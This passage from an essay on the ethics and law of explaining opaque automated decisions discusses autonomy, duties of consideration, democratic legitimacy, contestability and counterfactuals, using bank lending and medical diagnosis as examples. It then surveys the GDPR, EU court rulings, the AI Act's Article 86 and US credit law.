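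In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) bases a related argument on autonomy, the ability to shape one's life through deliberate choices. To prepare for life-changing decisions, people need to know what affects those decisions. An opaque process hides this, so it can reduce people's autonomy even if its decisions are reliable and fair. Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a program that chooses candidates for government jobs better than any person or other program could. Rejected applicants can have their applications reconsidered without AI, and the government is accountable for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, study abroad or keep her role in the student union.

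To meet this complaint, the government would have to publish the main patterns that connect answers with results, preferably before anyone applies. It wouldn't have to explain the program's inner workings.

The usual objection is that people will game the system. Vaassen concedes that if GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs and students find out, they may join without caring about debate, which would make membership a worse sign of ability. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use "gaming" only for behaviour that wins someone a result she doesn't deserve. An applicant who starts paying her bills on time to get a loan isn't gaming the system, because she has become a better borrower. They also warn that institutions may cite gaming to hide their own bad choices. If a bank fears that its model would stop working if applicants understood it,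 the bank may well be relying on shortcuts.

### Grounds the bank can defend

The applicant may also feel that nobody properly considered her. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that deciders have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties concern evidence and others concern what the decider does with it. One way to set out the argument is this:

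1. Anyone who decides about another person's important interests owes it to her to use adequate and morally permissible evidence, and to decide on considerations that justify the decision.
2. A decider who can't tell what a decision depends on can't make sure of this.
3. Institutions that use opaque models often can't tell.
4. So they may wrong the people they decide about, even when the decisions are correct.

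Grant and colleagues regard this as a strong reason against opaque systems, though other reasons could presumably outweigh it. The duty is mainly about considering the applicant properly, rather than what the bank tells her. If the bank knew it was refusing her because of her debts, it would have considered her properly even if its letter got lost in the post.

The bank can object that it did consider its applicants when it tested the model on thousands of past borrowers and found it accurate. The test is good evidence that the model predicts well, but not that its grounds are permissible. Suppose the network has learned that people who make payments to a cancer clinic default more often. That may be true, but many people would still think a lender shouldn't hold cancer treatment against anyone. The test results alone wouldn't reveal that the network was using those payments to make its predictions.

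Another objection is that loan officers don't fully know their own reasons either. A defender can accept this and reply that an officer who unknowingly marks an applicant down for her accent also fails to give her proper consideration. The duty is the same whether a person or a machine decides, and institutions already try to make people meet it by requiring them to give reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that this requirement serves the decider as much as the subject, since officials who have to explain themselves care about their reputation and their colleagues' approval. A model has no reputation to protect, so any such pressure has to fall on the people who choose and test it.

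### When the decider governs

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is concerned with institutions that use computers to govern, which means to settle and enforce the rules that others must follow. He argues that they owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person they decided about:

1. Power over others threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together.
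2. Those who govern must therefore do more than decide well. They must also follow proper procedures, and the people they govern must have authorised them.
3. They meet these conditions only if those people can find out that they do.
4. People can't find this out unless those who govern can explain how they reach their decisions.
5. So those who govern through opaque systems owe the community explanations.

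Lazar supports the third step with the example of a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random but keeps the choice secret and makes no record of it. When a constable tells you to pick up some litter, you can't check that he has any authority. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give him any.

Lazar argues that a government must show how it reached its decisions and that it had the right to make them, whereas some philosophers would say it need only show that the decisions are justified. People have good reason, for example, to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether it responds to features that matter, and who is responsible for it. He doesn't ask for a technical account of every decision. Where publicity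 would be dangerous, as with military uses, elected representatives can receive the explanation in private.

On this view, a correctly refused applicant may have no complaint of her own, even though everyone else has one. It is less clear that a single bank governs anybody, and it hardly governs an applicant who can go to another lender with a different model. But if every bank buys the same model, its maker in effect sets the terms on which a whole country borrows, and Lazar's argument becomes much stronger.

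### A refusal she can do nothing about

Suppose the bank's network counts growing up in a certain district against applicants. Among applicants with otherwise similar records, 24 per cent of those from the district default, compared with 12 per cent from elsewhere. The bank's limit is 20 per cent, so it refuses the woman, who is from the district. The prediction is accurate, and she can't change where she grew up.

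An explanation wouldn't help her get a loan from this bank. It might save her years of trying to improve her record, and she could look for a lender that ignores the district, but she gains little else on Vaassen's argument. Vredenburgh's argument adds a further benefit, because informed self-advocacy includes objecting to the rules.

The duties of consideration fit her case best. Of every 100 people like her whom the bank refuses, 76 would have repaid and have lost a loan they could have used. She would have defaulted, so she hasn't lost such a loan. But if a childhood address isn't a permissible ground, the bank has wronged all 100, including her, by judging them on it.

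The argument doesn't settle whether the bank may base its decision on the district. The bank can say that if it ignored the district, other borrowers would have to pay for the extra defaults. She can reply that she didn't choose where she grew up, and that the district may be a proxy for race. Lazar's argument is relevant even if the bank doesn't govern, because voters and legislators can't decide whether to allow such a rule unless they know that lenders use it.

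### The patient who wants the better diagnosis

Suppose a patient can choose between a model that diagnoses 95 people in 100 correctly without explanation and a doctor who gets 90 right and explains each diagnosis. Many people would choose the model, and London's comparison with drugs whose mechanism nobody knows supports that choice. The choice doesn't seem foolish, which counts against the view that explanations matter so much.

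Lazar answers that medicine has features that the use of power often lacks. Researchers can test a diagnostic model in trials, patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. When a court keeps a defendant in jail because of a prediction, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. The court isn't acting on the defendant's behalf, nor is a bank acting on an applicant's behalf when it tries to avoid losses. The patient also chose to accept an unexplained diagnosis, a choice the applicant wasn't given.

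A patient who prefers the more accurate method may still want to know what it relied on. Huang and Grote describe a man called Yaojun, whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would have put him at lower risk if he weren't vegan. Treating a vegan diet as a risk factor is usually sensible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Once he knows that his diet made the difference, he has grounds for thinking that the model's prediction is wrong in his case.

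### Is a false explanation worse than none?

The bank could give every refused applicant a sensible-sounding reason that had nothing to do with her refusal. Vredenburgh thinks false explanations are useless or harmful, because people change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals, or fail to hold anyone to account. An applicant who stays in her job for two years because of a false letter would have been better off with no letter, because she would have known that she didn't know the reason and might have asked again or gone elsewhere.

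An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for planning, though. Suppose the bank refused the applicant because of her address, but its letter cites her late payments. If the network would accept her with no late payments, the letter is still good advice for her next application.

The same letter makes the decision harder to challenge than if the lender had given no reason. She has no reason to object to a refusal over late payments, so she won't find out about the address. A lender with something to hide will prefer a reason that nobody would question. The letter also conceals the problem from journalists, regulators and others who might have noticed it on her behalf.

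An explanation that misstates the real reasons for a decision does less damage if someone independent reviews the decision. An appeal court can overturn a verdict that the judge's stated reasons don't support, whether or not they were her real reasons. But if the stated reasons do support the verdict, the court can't tell whether the judge really decided for a bad reason. A bank that doesn't know why its model refused an applicant should therefore say so, and give the applicant only statements that it has tested.

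### What an applicant can challenge

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to warrant a review. Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a better decision next time.

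Seeking recourse and contesting a decision usually require different facts. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Knowing about the experience is useful advice, but only the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for a complaint. An employer that reports the smallest change that would have led to acceptance may mention only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race even if race wasn't the main reason for his rejection.

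Somebody first has to find the counterfactual, a change to forbidden features that would reverse the decision. Changing an applicant's race or sex alone may make no difference, even if changing both would reverse the decision. If each of n forbidden features has one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

A counterfactual may also give someone only part of the case they need to make. Being told "With a higher score on the personality test, you would have had an interview" would have helped Behm, but he would still have had to show that his illness lowered the score and didn't affect his work. Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find clerical errors, and it would be simpler to show people their files. If the bank has an outdated figure for a woman's debts, she might discover the error from a counterfactual about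 her debts, but the bank may give her one about something else.

In a dispute, the institution and the applicant want different things, so Huang and Grote would let applicants put their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They warn against treating counterfactuals as an easy solution without this support.

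A bank might offer the model's track record instead of reasons, such as that it is right about 95 applicants in 100. This may justify using the model, and the bank is responsible for providing it. But an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal has to show that she may be one of the other five, and the figure doesn't help her do so because it is the same for everyone, whether or not the model was right about them. She also can't tell from the figure whether the model used a forbidden ground. If it did, she can object even if she would have defaulted and the prediction was therefore correct.

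### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed about what this right covered. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, interpreted it as requiring only general information about how a system works, such as the factors it considers and their overall weight.

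The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

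The words "actually applied" rule out a merely plausible account. So the GDPR requires the actual reasons for a decision, at least in outline, in a form that a layperson can follow. The court's suggestion about different data may not always meet this requirement, because a counterfactual, like the one about extra income in the first worked example, can be true without identifying anything that counted against the applicant.

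A company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Cofone and Strandburg similarly recommend disclosing different things to different audiences, rather than everything or nothing.

Vaassen worried that a company could escape the GDPR's requirements by giving a person a minimal role in the decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

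Vaassen also complained that the draft of the EU's AI Act did not promise explanations to the people affected. Article 86 of the final Act lets them demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article covers certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply even if an official made the final decision, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The wording clearly requires an intelligible account, but it is less clear that the "main elements" must be the features that drove the model's output. A bank might argue that its official's stated grounds are enough.

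Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amendment doesn't seem to have changed the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the postponed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can achieve with Article 86 before December 2027.

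American credit law is the most explicit about operative reasons. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, and it can't just say that she failed to reach a certain score. The official interpretation requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she may learn that her car's age mattered without learning whether it was too old or too new.

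This duty remains in force. Congress put the right to a statement of reasons into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a regulator can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance. The rule has no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't find out why its network refused someone can't comply by picking the most likely reasons from a standard list.
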